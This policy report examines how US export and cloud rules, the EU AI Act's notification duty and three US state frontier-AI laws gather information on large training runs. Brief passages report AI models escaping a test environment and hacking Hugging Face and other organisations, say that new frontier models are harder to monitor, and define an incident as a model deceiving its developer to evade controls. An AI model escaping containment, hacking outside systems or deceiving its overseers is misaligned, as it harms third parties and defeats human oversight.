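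Several companies warned that foreign customers would switch to foreign clouds rather than submit to American checks or risk losing their accounts. The Commerce Department said it had tried to keep costs down for American businesses, but that does not answer the objection, which weakens only if other countries adopt similar rules or foreign clouds cannot get equally good chips.

Commenters worried that the rule would conflict with European and Californian data protection law. Commerce said those laws either did not protect the information it wanted or allowed exceptions for collecting it. A provider also cannot identify its foreign customers without asking all its customers where they are from, so Americans would have had to show that the rule did not apply to them.

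Much of this trouble came from using one rule to cover both hacking and large training runs. Hackers rent small servers, so a rule against hacking has to cover small accounts. A separate rule for large training runs with a high threshold, like the one Egan and Heim proposed, would have exempted almost every cloud user, because very few customers do such runs.

### Where the proposal stands

The comment period closed on 29 April 2024. As of December 2026, Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule or formally withdrawn the proposal. No general duty to identify foreign cloud customers has therefore taken effect, nearly six years after Trump ordered one.

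Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025, which ended its instructions on training reports and resellers, but he left his own 2021 order in place. Commerce could still use that order to finish the identification program and perhaps to impose part of the reseller duties, since the order covers anyone who sublets a server. Requiring training reports would take a new order. The proposed rule carries out both orders together, so Commerce would probably have to revise it and ask for comments again.

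Support from administrations of both parties protected the legal authority but did not produce a rule. Biden's officials kept Trump's order and built on it, but they took three years to publish a proposed rule and did not finish it in their remaining year. Partisan reversal explains the loss of the training reports but not the failure of the identification program, which seems more likely to have resulted from slow rulemaking and industry's concern about costs.

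### Export approvals and the AI diffusion rule

Export controls can produce similar information, because a company that wants American chips will answer questions to get them. Under BIS's validated end-user program, a foreign company that has passed a US government review can receive controlled goods without a separate license for each shipment. BIS opened the program to data centers in October 2024. Applicants had to provide information on their customers, ownership and security, and agree to visits by US officials. The visits gave BIS a way to check this information, which both the survey of developers and the cloud proposal lacked. However, the program was voluntary, and a data center that already had the chips it needed gained nothing by joining.

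In its last week, the Biden administration issued a far broader measure, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI diffusion rule. It required licenses for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, faced few limits. Countries under an arms embargo could get almost none of the chips, and the rest faced caps on how much computing power they could import. BIS would have needed regular figures on where the chips were to enforce these caps. It also split the data center program into two versions, one for companies operating in many countries and one for those operating in a single country.

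The rule dealt with renting too. For some shipments to the favored countries, the buyer had to certify that it would not pass the chips on to other countries, even by renting out access to them. According to a summary on JD Supra, BIS had to receive this certificate before the first shipment if the order exceeded 253 million in total processing performance (TPP). TPP is BIS's measure of chip power and multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit was:

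253,000,000 ÷ 16,000 ≈ 16,000 chips

The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example had a cluster of that size.

The diffusion rule also placed controls on the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foreign customer that trained such a model on American servers might take the weights home, which would be an export. BIS therefore made such training a "red flag", its term for a sign that a company should investigate before going ahead. Cloud providers would have had to look into their largest foreign customers even without a separate reporting law.

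Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the changes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Industry and allied governments had protested against it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In guidance published the same day as the announcement, BIS warned that a license might be necessary if a cloud company used American chips to train models for a Chinese military or intelligence purpose, and it listed signs that a data center might be a front. The guidance created no duty to report.

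For the next eighteen months the diffusion rule stayed in the regulations without effect. The rule had moved the 2023 license requirement for Chinese subsidiaries to a different section, so after BIS said it would not enforce the rule, companies asked whether the older requirement still applied, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026, more than a year later, that it did.

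### License conditions in 2026

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy on selling some advanced chips directly to China, replacing a presumption that licenses would be refused with case-by-case review. The conditions include a limit on shipments of a product to China and Macau, which may not exceed half the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States. The buyer must also use "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. This means a Chinese company must check its own customers on behalf of the US government, and American officials would find it hard to inspect the results inside China.

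The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went much further on 16 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later. The rule formally repealed the diffusion rule and extended export controls to renting chips. It did this by making a chip's license depend on who would use the chip remotely, without declaring cloud computing an export.

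An exporter now needs a license if it knows its chips will go into a data center that gives companies from Macau or the embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP. If a data center abroad takes on such customers after receiving the chips, its owner or operator needs the license. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products. It decides license applications for other uses case by case, so the rule is closer to the threshold Egan and Heim favored than to the ban they opposed.

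The threshold is low:

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

At 40% utilization, 750 H100s perform 3 × 10^17 operations per second and would take about 13 months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and more than ten years to reach 10^26. The cluster threshold in Biden's order was about 130 times higher. BIS also adds together the computing power of data centers whose networks let them share work as a single facility. A customer could still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected companies, and none of them would see the total.

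Exporters and data centers have to investigate their customers, including whether people in the listed countries indirectly own them. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a data center cannot protect itself by not asking. But it applies for a license only if it finds a covered customer. BIS will therefore receive details about Chinese companies that rent large amounts of computing power, but will have to ask for them if a British or Indian company rents more.

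A second part of the rule now requires exporters to get a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where Commerce sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. BIS should therefore learn of most large new shipments to these five countries, through either a license application or a report. If it compiled the figures, it would have the beginnings of a register of large clusters there.

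The rule probably does not reach data centers inside the United States, since a chip that an American company buys and uses at home never leaves the country. A Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia would therefore fall outside the rule, although the 2024 cloud proposal would clearly have covered such a company.

### How lasting the new controls are

BIS could act this fast because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it change its rules without asking for comments first. Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that Commerce relied on this power. The cloud proposal went through two rounds of comments and never took effect. But a later administration can use the same power to remove the rule, and BIS gave up the diffusion rule after only four months.

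The new control has some political support. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, praised it in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), and concern about Chinese access to chips is common in both parties. But Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier rental deals could be challenged, and it advises companies to comment on the threshold before the deadline of 19 January 2027. BIS may also have had limited influence over the rule, although it will have to process the licenses. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

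### Bills on remote access and chip location

A statute would be harder to undo. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. It would let BIS require licenses for remote access and punish violations, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains. BIS could then act without a chip crossing a border, and could regulate Chinese customers of data centers in the United States. Senators McCormick, a Republican, and Wyden, a Democrat, had introduced a companion bill in December 2025, according to *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from McCormick's office. The think tank IAPS supports the idea but argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. The bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to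 the law firm Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026), and it does not appear to have passed the Senate since.

In June 2026, Moolenaar and the Democrat Josh Gottheimer introduced a more modest bill, the Cloud Security Act. Under it, cloud providers could voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department (IANS, 2026, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*). This might bring in useful tips, but it would depend on providers choosing to report their own paying customers.

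The Chip Security Act would require chip makers to build in ways of detecting smuggling, according to the advocacy group FDD Action (2026). The Act's supporters want chips to be able to confirm their location. One method is for a trusted server to send a chip a coded message and time the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 2,000 kilometers round trip, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometers and cannot be in China. BIS could check an exporter's records against such replies, but the replies would not show who was renting the chip.

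The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026. As of July, senators planned to add it to the annual defense bill, which Congress usually passes in December, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report republished by Senator Banks's office. The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report illegal chip exports, according to Senator Warner's office (2026). If that bill became law, a data center employee could have a financial reason to tell BIS what the owner had left out. Any of these bills that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

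## The EU duty to notify large general-purpose models

The European Union wrote its duty into a statute, the AI Act, whereas the American measures described so far rested on executive orders and agency rules. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Since 2 August 2025, a company that offers a very large general-purpose model in the EU has had to notify the European Commission. A year later the Commission gained the power to fine companies that fail to do so. The Commission enforces the duty through its AI Office, and national authorities have no role in enforcement.

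The duty covers models but not hardware. A company that owns 100,000 chips and rents them all out has nothing to report under it, although the 2023 US order would have required the company to report the cluster.

### The presumption at 10^25 FLOP

Article 51 of the Act creates a category of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A model belongs to this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also decide to add a model to the category.

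A run that just reaches the threshold takes about 7 million H100-hours at 40% utilization. At $2 per H100-hour, that costs about $14 million, which many companies can afford.

The duty falls on the "provider", the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The duty applies wherever the company is based and whether or not it charges for the model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company puts a model on the market when, for example, it offers the model as a download, through a cloud service or in a chatbot. Internal use also counts if the model is essential to a service that the company sells to others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. The guidelines do not bind companies, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

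The Act's definition excludes models that companies use only for research, development or prototyping before release. A company that trained a model with 10^27 FLOP would therefore probably not have to give notice, as long as it never intended to offer the model in Europe or run its services on it. The US order would have covered that training run because it applied to development itself.

### When notice falls due

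Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission "without delay", and no later than two weeks after the model meets the threshold or it becomes known that the model will. Lawmakers explained the second trigger in a recital, part of the law's explanatory preamble. According to the text reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, training takes "considerable planning" and companies allocate computing power in advance, so they can know before a run ends that it will cross the threshold. Early notice also lets the AI Office deal with a company before it releases a model's weights to the public, after which safety measures are harder to apply.

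The Commission expects providers to estimate their total before the main training run begins. Take the developer from the earlier example, with 16,000 chips and a 65-day run. Its chips perform about 5.5 × 10^23 operations a day, so the model crosses the threshold after:

10^25 ÷ (5.5 × 10^23) ≈ 18 days

If the developer finishes its estimate on the day training starts, its notice is due by day 14, four days before the model crosses the threshold and about seven weeks before the run ends. Developers usually settle the final configuration about two weeks before training, which would move the deadline to roughly the first day of the run, so the Commission learns of a run at about the time it starts. The notice does not delay the run, and the developer needs no permission to continue.

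A provider whose estimate falls below 10^25 FLOP has to keep counting the compute it uses on the model, even after release. If it trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later uses another 2 × 10^24 to improve it, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^25 and the provider must give notice.

### What providers must tell the Commission

The provider submits a short notice that gives its compute estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explains how it arrived at the number, including any approximations. It sends the notice through EU SEND, a secure platform also used for reporting serious incidents, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

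The Commission doesn't ask where the chips are or which cloud company was used, but a provider's description of how it estimated training compute may still reveal details of the run. A provider that estimates from hardware would normally have to mention the chips it used and the hours they ran, and one that estimates from the model's design would have to mention the number of parameters and training tokens.

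A provider can argue in its notice that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. It must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast test scores, and the European Commission strongly advises it to add details of the model's architecture, size and training data. Officials may therefore learn more about a model if its provider contests the classification than if it accepts it. The provider cannot use safety measures as an argument, since a model that needs them still poses the risk. The provider's extra duties, which include assessing risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against theft, continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument, those duties end, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially.

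This exception will probably matter more as models grow, because the test is whether a model is among the most advanced at the time of the notice. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP that met the test in 2024 may be far behind the most advanced models two years later.

If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model anyway and fine the provider. It can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in an annex to the Act such as parameter count, training data size and number of business users. A panel of independent scientists can issue a "qualified alert" to prompt the Commission to examine a model. After six months, a provider with new evidence can ask the Commission to reconsider such a designation.

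Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The list would combine individual notices into a public register. But the article does not require the list to include each model's training compute, so readers might learn only that a model is on it.

### Which computing counts

As a general rule, providers count all computing that contributes to a model's capabilities. Besides the rules on synthetic data and failed experiments, the guidelines settle several questions that the US order left open. Every operation counts the same whatever its number format, so a developer cannot halve its reported total by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic. A company that merges the weights of two models that each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP has to add the two figures, which puts the merged model over the threshold.

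The rules are more lenient for distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. The provider need not count the computing that went into the larger model. A company could train a large "teacher" for internal use and sell only a "student" that took 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The student would be below the threshold even if it had most of the teacher's abilities. The company might not have to report the teacher either, because it never put it on the market. The Commission could argue that the teacher was essential to a product, but only if officials knew about it. The Commission could also designate the student based on its test scores, but officials would first have to test it.

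The guidelines permit a 30% error, so a provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP can comply even if the true figure is 1.17 × 10^25.

### Companies that modify someone else's model

The Commission did not want a notice from each of the thousands of companies that adapt existing models. A company that modifies another's model therefore becomes a provider only if the change is significant, meaning that it takes more than a third of the original training compute. For the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model in the example, a company would have to use more than 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP on the modification to become a provider.

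If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and cannot estimate it, a fixed number applies. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of the threshold:

10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

A modifier that cannot find out how much compute was used to train the example model therefore becomes a provider after using little more than a quarter of the compute that would otherwise make it one. Original developers may prefer to keep their figures secret, so their customers could easily be in this position. Once a modifier of a systemic-risk model passes the limit, it must notify the Commission as if the model were its own. The Commission expects few companies to pass the limit at present.

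The European Commission treats everything that a provider builds on one large pre-training run as a single model, before and after release, so the original developer's own changes don't create a new one. If a company sells five products from the same run, the list could contain one entry for all of them. This suits compute monitoring because each entry is tied to a training run, but outsiders would find it hard to match the list to product names.

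### Documentation of compute and energy

Most providers of general-purpose models, including models trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP, must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. The Commission generally regards a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can produce language, images or video from text. Providers of open-source models are exempt from this duty unless the model poses systemic risk.

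Annex XI of the Act lists the contents. The provider must state the computing used for training, for instance as a number of operations, along with the training time and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. Based on the power figures of Sastry and colleagues, the 16,000 chips in the example draw about 20 megawatts before cooling and networking. Over 65 days they would use:

20 MW × 65 × 24 hours ≈ 31,000 megawatt-hours

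An official could use a metered energy figure to check the reported compute, because a company that reported a quarter of its true total would have to explain an electricity bill four times higher than the reported total implies. However, the annex lets a provider that does not know its energy use calculate it from the compute, and an official cannot use that figure to check the compute it was calculated from.

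The Commission gave low priority for 2026 to further rules on energy reporting, which could close this gap, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which draws on an internal note seen by the news service MLex. Separate EU reports on data centers' energy use cover buildings and do not identify the models that companies train in them.

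### A year of duties without penalties

Providers that were training or planning a systemic-risk model on 2 August 2025, and meant to release it afterwards, had two weeks to notify the Commission. Providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. These models include Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024 and trained with almost four times the threshold amount of compute. A list of notified models could therefore be missing some of the best-known ones until August 2027.

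During the first year, the Commission could classify models but could not fine anyone. It relied on cooperation and encouraged companies to talk informally with the AI Office while training their models. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

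The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the Office's approach up to then as very cooperative. The requests went to dozens of companies, as Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported, and providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions.

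Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the Commission's requests to AI developers in an interview for Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor for misuse after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Some leading developers got no request because officials had already been in close contact with them. Virkkunen did not mention training compute.

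### Incidents and models still in testing

In July 2026, just before the powers took effect, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai. But Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the Act. Either that notice came after the blog post, or Benifei did not know about it.

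By October the Commission was looking into both OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organizations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. The exclusion for models in development supports the companies' view that it doesn't. But the Commission holds that a model's life begins when its main training run starts, and that the provider must manage the model's risks from then on. The Commission's reading fits the notification duty better, since a company may have to notify a model weeks before it is finished. No court has ruled on the point yet.

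In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their security and risk assessment in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Stan reported that the unit handling this work had 36 staff in July. It can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser from the University of Oxford. That is enough people to read notices and send letters, but fully evaluating even a few models a year would occupy much of the unit.

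### What the 2026 amending law changed

On 19 November 2025, a little over a year after the AI Act entered into force, the European Commission proposed amendments known as the AI omnibus. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* marks them up in the text of the Act. The Commission's proposal, as circulated by the Council of the EU, notes that the duties on general-purpose models already applied by then. Most of the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, did not yet apply.

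The amending law delayed most of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, moved to 2 August 2028. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the law also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without consent.

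The notification duty has not changed. The European Commission's *Article 52* has no amendment marks in the version of the Act consolidated on 27 July 2026, so the two-week deadline and the public list both remain. Enforcement against providers of general-purpose models also began on the original date. The duty was easier to put into practice than the high-risk rules because it needed nothing from national governments. According to 高, only eight member states had told the Commission their contact points for supervising AI by March 2026, though these were due the previous August.

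### The list and the aging threshold

It is unclear how many models companies have notified to the Commission and whether it has published the list. Many models should be above the threshold by now. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months.

If frontier training compute has kept growing four- to fivefold a year since Llama 3.1 405B came out, the largest runs in December 2026 use roughly 1 to 2 × 10^27 FLOP, or 100 to 200 times the threshold.

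The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Article 51(3), as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, requires it to amend the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It took the first steps in October 2025, when its Joint Research Centre published six studies on general-purpose models that covered the compute threshold among other subjects, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). In February 2026 the internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. Experts and several governments asked for an update, but Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to one by April. In May, the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* still described the threshold as "currently under review", and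 no change appears to have followed.

The case for raising the compute threshold is that 36 people cannot closely supervise tens of providers' models, many of them well behind the leaders. The law firm Pinsent Masons published a more cautious view in July 2025. It agreed that the threshold should change over time, but cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek as evidence that companies can reach frontier capabilities with less compute, and called for measures of capability alongside the threshold.

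The Act uses one compute threshold to decide both which models providers must report to the Commission and which providers must assess and reduce risks. If the Commission raised it to 10^26 to spare smaller developers the risk duties, it would also stop receiving notices about runs between 10^25 and 10^26. Separate thresholds would avoid this, with a low one for notices, which take providers little effort, and a higher one for the other duties. This would probably require amending the Act, because Articles 51 and 52 tie the notice to the systemic-risk classification.

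### Checking what providers declare

The provider supplies all the information in a notice. In November 2026 three nonprofit groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, criticized this in an open letter to EU leaders. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk's summary of the letter, they argued that the most demanding duties rest on self-declaration, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about compute use and test results. They also wanted the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes Uuk's newsletter, also campaigns for strict AI rules.

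On paper, the Commission can already demand a provider's documents, fine a provider that supplies incorrect or misleading information, and evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted two weeks before the powers took effect, lists what a provider may have to open up: the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access the provider's own employees have. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work and make the provider switch off logging so the company cannot see what they test. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

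These powers suit questions about what a model can do, and work less well for the question of how much computing went into it. With the weights, an expert can count the parameters, which gives one of the two factors in the usual formula. The number of training tokens leaves no such exact trace. To bring the 400-billion-parameter model under the threshold, its developer would have to understate the tokens:

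10^25 ÷ (6 × 4 × 10^11) ≈ 4.2 × 10^12

To stay below the notification threshold, the provider would have to report fewer than 4.2 trillion training tokens instead of 15 trillion. A lie this large would be risky because an expert might find the lower figure implausible for a model that performs so well, and the Commission could then demand training logs and invoices. An understatement of a few tens of percent near the threshold would be much harder to prove, but it would also matter less.

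People who work with a provider can report violations to the AI Office through a secure whistleblower tool that the provider does not control. Customers that build on a model can also file complaints, though they are unlikely to know how much computing its developer used.

The open letter is therefore right about capacity, but less so if it implies that the Commission lacks authority over providers. The Commission has legal access that the US Bureau of Industry and Security never wrote into its proposed rule, but there is no public sign that it has used that access to check a compute figure. Article 91 lets the Commission demand information from a model's provider, but does not mention the cloud company that rented out the chips. Officials can ask the provider for its cloud bills, but they cannot use that article to get the same bills from the cloud company for comparison. A developer that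 trains in its own data center has no cloud bills to show.

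## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

After the federal reporting duty ended in January 2025, three states passed laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in September 2025. New York followed in December with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. All three cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the old federal threshold. They deal mainly with safety policies and accidents, and none requires developers to report how much computing they used. New York and Illinois will also start public lists of large developers in January 2027.

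### Which developers the laws cover

The three laws share most of their definitions. A frontier model is a broadly useful model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and later fine-tuning counts toward the total. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces SB 53 in full. Under that law, a company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past that number of operations. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

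Most of the duties fall on large developers. A run of 10^26 operations costs about $139 million at $2 per chip-hour, so a well-funded start-up with little revenue could train a frontier model and avoid most of the rules. It would only have to publish a short report when it released the model and report serious incidents to the state. The civil penalty clauses cover only large developers, so an attorney general could not use them to fine the start-up for failing to make either report.

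| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | December 2025; final version 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Agency in charge | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
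| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York |
| Public list of large developers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Duty to report training compute, cluster size or a coming run | No | No | No |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to JD Supra, the New York legislature originally set the maximum penalties at $10 million and $30 million but cut them to $1 million and $3 million in the final version.

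### What developers publish and what they file

A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report with the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and a summary of the risk assessments. The required contents do not include training compute, and the developer can black out trade secrets.

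State offices also receive, in confidence, reports of "critical safety incidents" and summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from a developer's use of its own models inside the company. The summaries are normally due every three months. They could alert officials to a powerful model that a company uses but never sells, which the EU duty could miss. But California lets the developer choose a different schedule by writing to the state, while New York and Illinois require their offices to agree to it.

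The public cannot obtain these filings through records requests. CalMatters (2025) reported that California officials can share incident reports with the governor and legislators, possibly with redactions.

Illinois added an annual audit by an independent firm, which no other US jurisdiction requires, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor can read unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its framework and the law's safety rules. It would have a reason to examine compute figures only if the framework relied on them, for instance by requiring new safety tests each time training compute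 doubled.

### The developer lists in New York and Illinois

From January 2027, a large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model wholly or partly in New York or Illinois. The statement identifies the company, its offices in the state, its main owners and three people officials can contact. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) requires a privately held company to name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, but a publicly traded company only has to name an owner of 50% or more. The state publishes a list of the companies that have filed. Developers renew the statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, or sooner if the information changes.

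These lists are registers of companies. A company's first filing will suggest that it has trained a model above 10^26 operations or is about to, but the lists will not show its later runs. A listed company could start five more runs before its next renewal and then file the same names and addresses.

Failing to file costs $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. That is less than 0.1% of the revenue of even the smallest company with this duty, though the attorney general could probably seek the larger penalties as well. A state will also find it hard to spot a company that should have filed but hasn't, because each developer decides for itself whether it has passed 10^26 operations and no official receives a figure to check.

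Officials may be able to add that figure themselves. Both statutes require the statement to contain "all the information required by" the agency, so officials might need only a new form to ask about training compute or the location of clusters. New York's office can also consider additional reporting requirements if they would improve safety and transparency. The law firm Wiley highlights this rulemaking power in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A developer could object that a question about hardware goes beyond the purpose of a statement about ownership and contacts, but that objection is weaker in New York because the office has broader power.

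Large developers also pay the cost of running each program, in shares that the agency sets. This gives officials funding tied to the register, which the Commerce Department lacked for its 2024 survey.

California has no list of developers. Another new state law, AB 1405, will create a register in 2029, but only of firms that audit AI systems, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). SB 53 calls for a consortium to plan a public computing cluster, CalCompute, and to survey the state's public, private and nonprofit cloud infrastructure once, by 1 January 2027. That part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it, and the survey would soon be out of date.

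### How 10^26 moved into state law

In 2024, California legislators used the federal order's interim figure in SB 1047, a stricter safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. They used it again in SB 53, and both bills repeat the federal wording, "integer or floating-point operations". New York's RAISE Act used the same number even before it was amended, according to *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*, by the law firm Falcon Rappaport & Berkman. Illinois copied the number in 2026.

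The federal order required companies to report a training run that passed the threshold. Under the state laws, a company that passes the same threshold becomes subject to rules about safety policies but does not have to report the run.

The state laws' threshold is 10^26 operations, so they cover far fewer models than the EU's duty. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 33 publicly known models, from 12 developers, at or above 10^25 FLOP in June 2025. Far fewer had passed 10^26. But if training compute has grown as Erben and colleagues estimated, the largest runs in December 2026 are already 10 to 20 times the state threshold.

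Only the legislatures can change the figure. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and send recommendations to the legislature, starting by 1 January 2027. It has to consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. Because outsiders can verify very little without compute figures, the department could recommend that companies report them. New York's office must include any recommended updates in an annual report from 2028, and the Illinois agency must do so from 2029.

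### The first year of SB 53

California has released little evidence of what SB 53 has produced. The state's Office of Emergency Services must publish its first incident summary in January 2027, which will leave out company names.

The best-known test of SB 53, the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, produced no mandatory report. The state said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident. Stolen model weights and loss of control count only if somebody is hurt or killed. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts, but such a risk must involve more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.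 A hack of another company that injures nobody can easily fall outside all four.

New York and Illinois copied these definitions, so their 72-hour deadline would probably not have produced a report either. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Pho that Newsom should have signed the earlier one.

In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) still judge the law fairly favorably, calling it a "critical first step". They say it lets companies design their own safety practices while giving government the means to check the companies' claims. They think California now needs better evaluators, fuller information on serious incidents, and a response to AI systems that could automate AI research. One of the report's writers has since joined the state office that receives the incident reports, and another has joined the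 AI developer Anthropic.

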